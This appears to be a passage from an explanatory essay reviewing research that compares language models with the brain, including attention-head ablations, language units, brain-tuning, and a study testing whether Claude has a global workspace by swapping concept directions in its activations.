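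The most striking evidence from Pinier and colleagues comes from the models' attention heads rather than the EEG scores. Many heads, which they call novelty heads, attended mainly to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People also tended to look at that symbol, and the attention of the strongest novelty heads correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.37. Yet removing novelty heads did less damage, on average, than removing heads at random. A head's attention shares always add up to one, so even a head with little influence on the answer must attend to something.

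The similarity to human gaze is hard to interpret. It came mostly from five patterns in which the symbol that occurs once is also the right answer. People may have looked at that symbol because it stood out or because they had worked out the answer.

By contrast, heads that attended to repeated symbols, such as the As, had attention patterns that correlated negatively with human gaze in every model, yet removing them reduced performance by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. On this task, a head's similarity to human gaze was a poor guide to how much it contributed to correct answers. The ablations compared heads within each model, so they do not show whether models with more brain-like heads score higher.

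Two other studies found a closer connection between a model's likeness to the brain and its performance. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) searched language models for language units. They used the method neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language regions, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. Removing these units impaired the models' use of language, while removing random units did not. The language units also aligned more closely with human brain activity than random units did.

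This is compatible with the results from Pinier and colleagues. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that responded to language, then found that these units both mattered for language and resembled the brain. Both findings could follow from how they chose the units. Pinier and colleagues chose heads for their resemblance to the brain, which tests more directly whether resemblance identifies the parts that matter.

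Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, directly reduced the alignment between language models and brains by training the models to predict brain activity poorly. The models then did worse on other tasks, which is the best evidence that alignment and capability are connected. But a person's brain activity while reading depends on what the words mean, so training that removes whatever predicts this activity may also remove information about meaning, which most language tasks need. The drop in performance would then show that this information is useful, but a model could still hold it in a form quite unlike the brain's.

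The result also concerns a loss of alignment, so it does not show that making a capable model more brain-like would improve it, or that the more brain-like of two models is more capable. Toneva has tried training models to be more brain-like, which she calls brain-tuning. She writes that a model tuned on brain recordings of people listening to speech became "a better general listener" and could predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories. This is promising for studying the brain, but predicting brain activity is still a measure of a model's likeness to the brain rather than its capability.

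### A workspace inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared Anthropic's Claude models with a theory of the brain rather than with brain recordings. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work at the same time without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time. The theory has rivals, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

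They looked for something in the models with five properties that the theory gives to the workspace:

1. The model can report its contents.
2. The model can bring something into it on request.
3. Reasoning passes through it.
4. Many different operations can use the same content.
5. Routine processing goes on without it.

They searched only for the first property and then tested for the others. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction v in the model's activations. Averaged over a thousand texts, a small push along v makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The product v·h measures how strongly the activations h dispose the model to produce the token at some point, even if it never does. To swap two concepts, they exchanged the amounts of their two directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged.

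Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the direction representing it was active in the model's middle layers. When researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

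In another test, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed all three answers appropriately. But across 16 kinds of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

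For a typical concept, these directions accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation in the activations that represented it. When the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category and name it, swapping that small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other 93% or so.

The experiment closest to the theory used a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Evidently the model also had information about the passage's language in another form, which it used for the routine task. More generally, suppressing the most active directions impaired the model's more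 complex reasoning but left its language fluent.

Claude also differs from the brain. In the theory, the workspace broadcasts back to the processors through loops of activity, while Claude's layers run once, in order, for each token. Claude has no clearly separate processors for different kinds of input, and it is uncertain whether information enters its workspace with the sudden surge of activity that the theory describes. The evidence also comes from Anthropic and is mostly about its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed while they were commenting on drafts, partly in response to their questions.

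The study supports the claim that the model's processing resembles a person's at a fairly coarse level. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order, much as a person would think of those numbers while doing the calculation. The result does not show how the model performs each addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers in a way quite unlike the method taught in school.

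It also supports predictions about which tasks a model would do worse if its workspace failed. For example, the model should still write good Spanish but have trouble naming the language's famous authors. These predictions do not show whether an intact model reasons better than a person. People can usually hold about four separate items in mind, while Gurnee and colleagues found up to about 25 of their directions clearly active at once. These counts do not show that Claude can handle six times as many ideas, because several directions may belong to one idea, as with "big" and "bigger", and the basic method misses ideas that have no single-token name. To compare the two capacities, researchers would have to give people and the model the same memory test.
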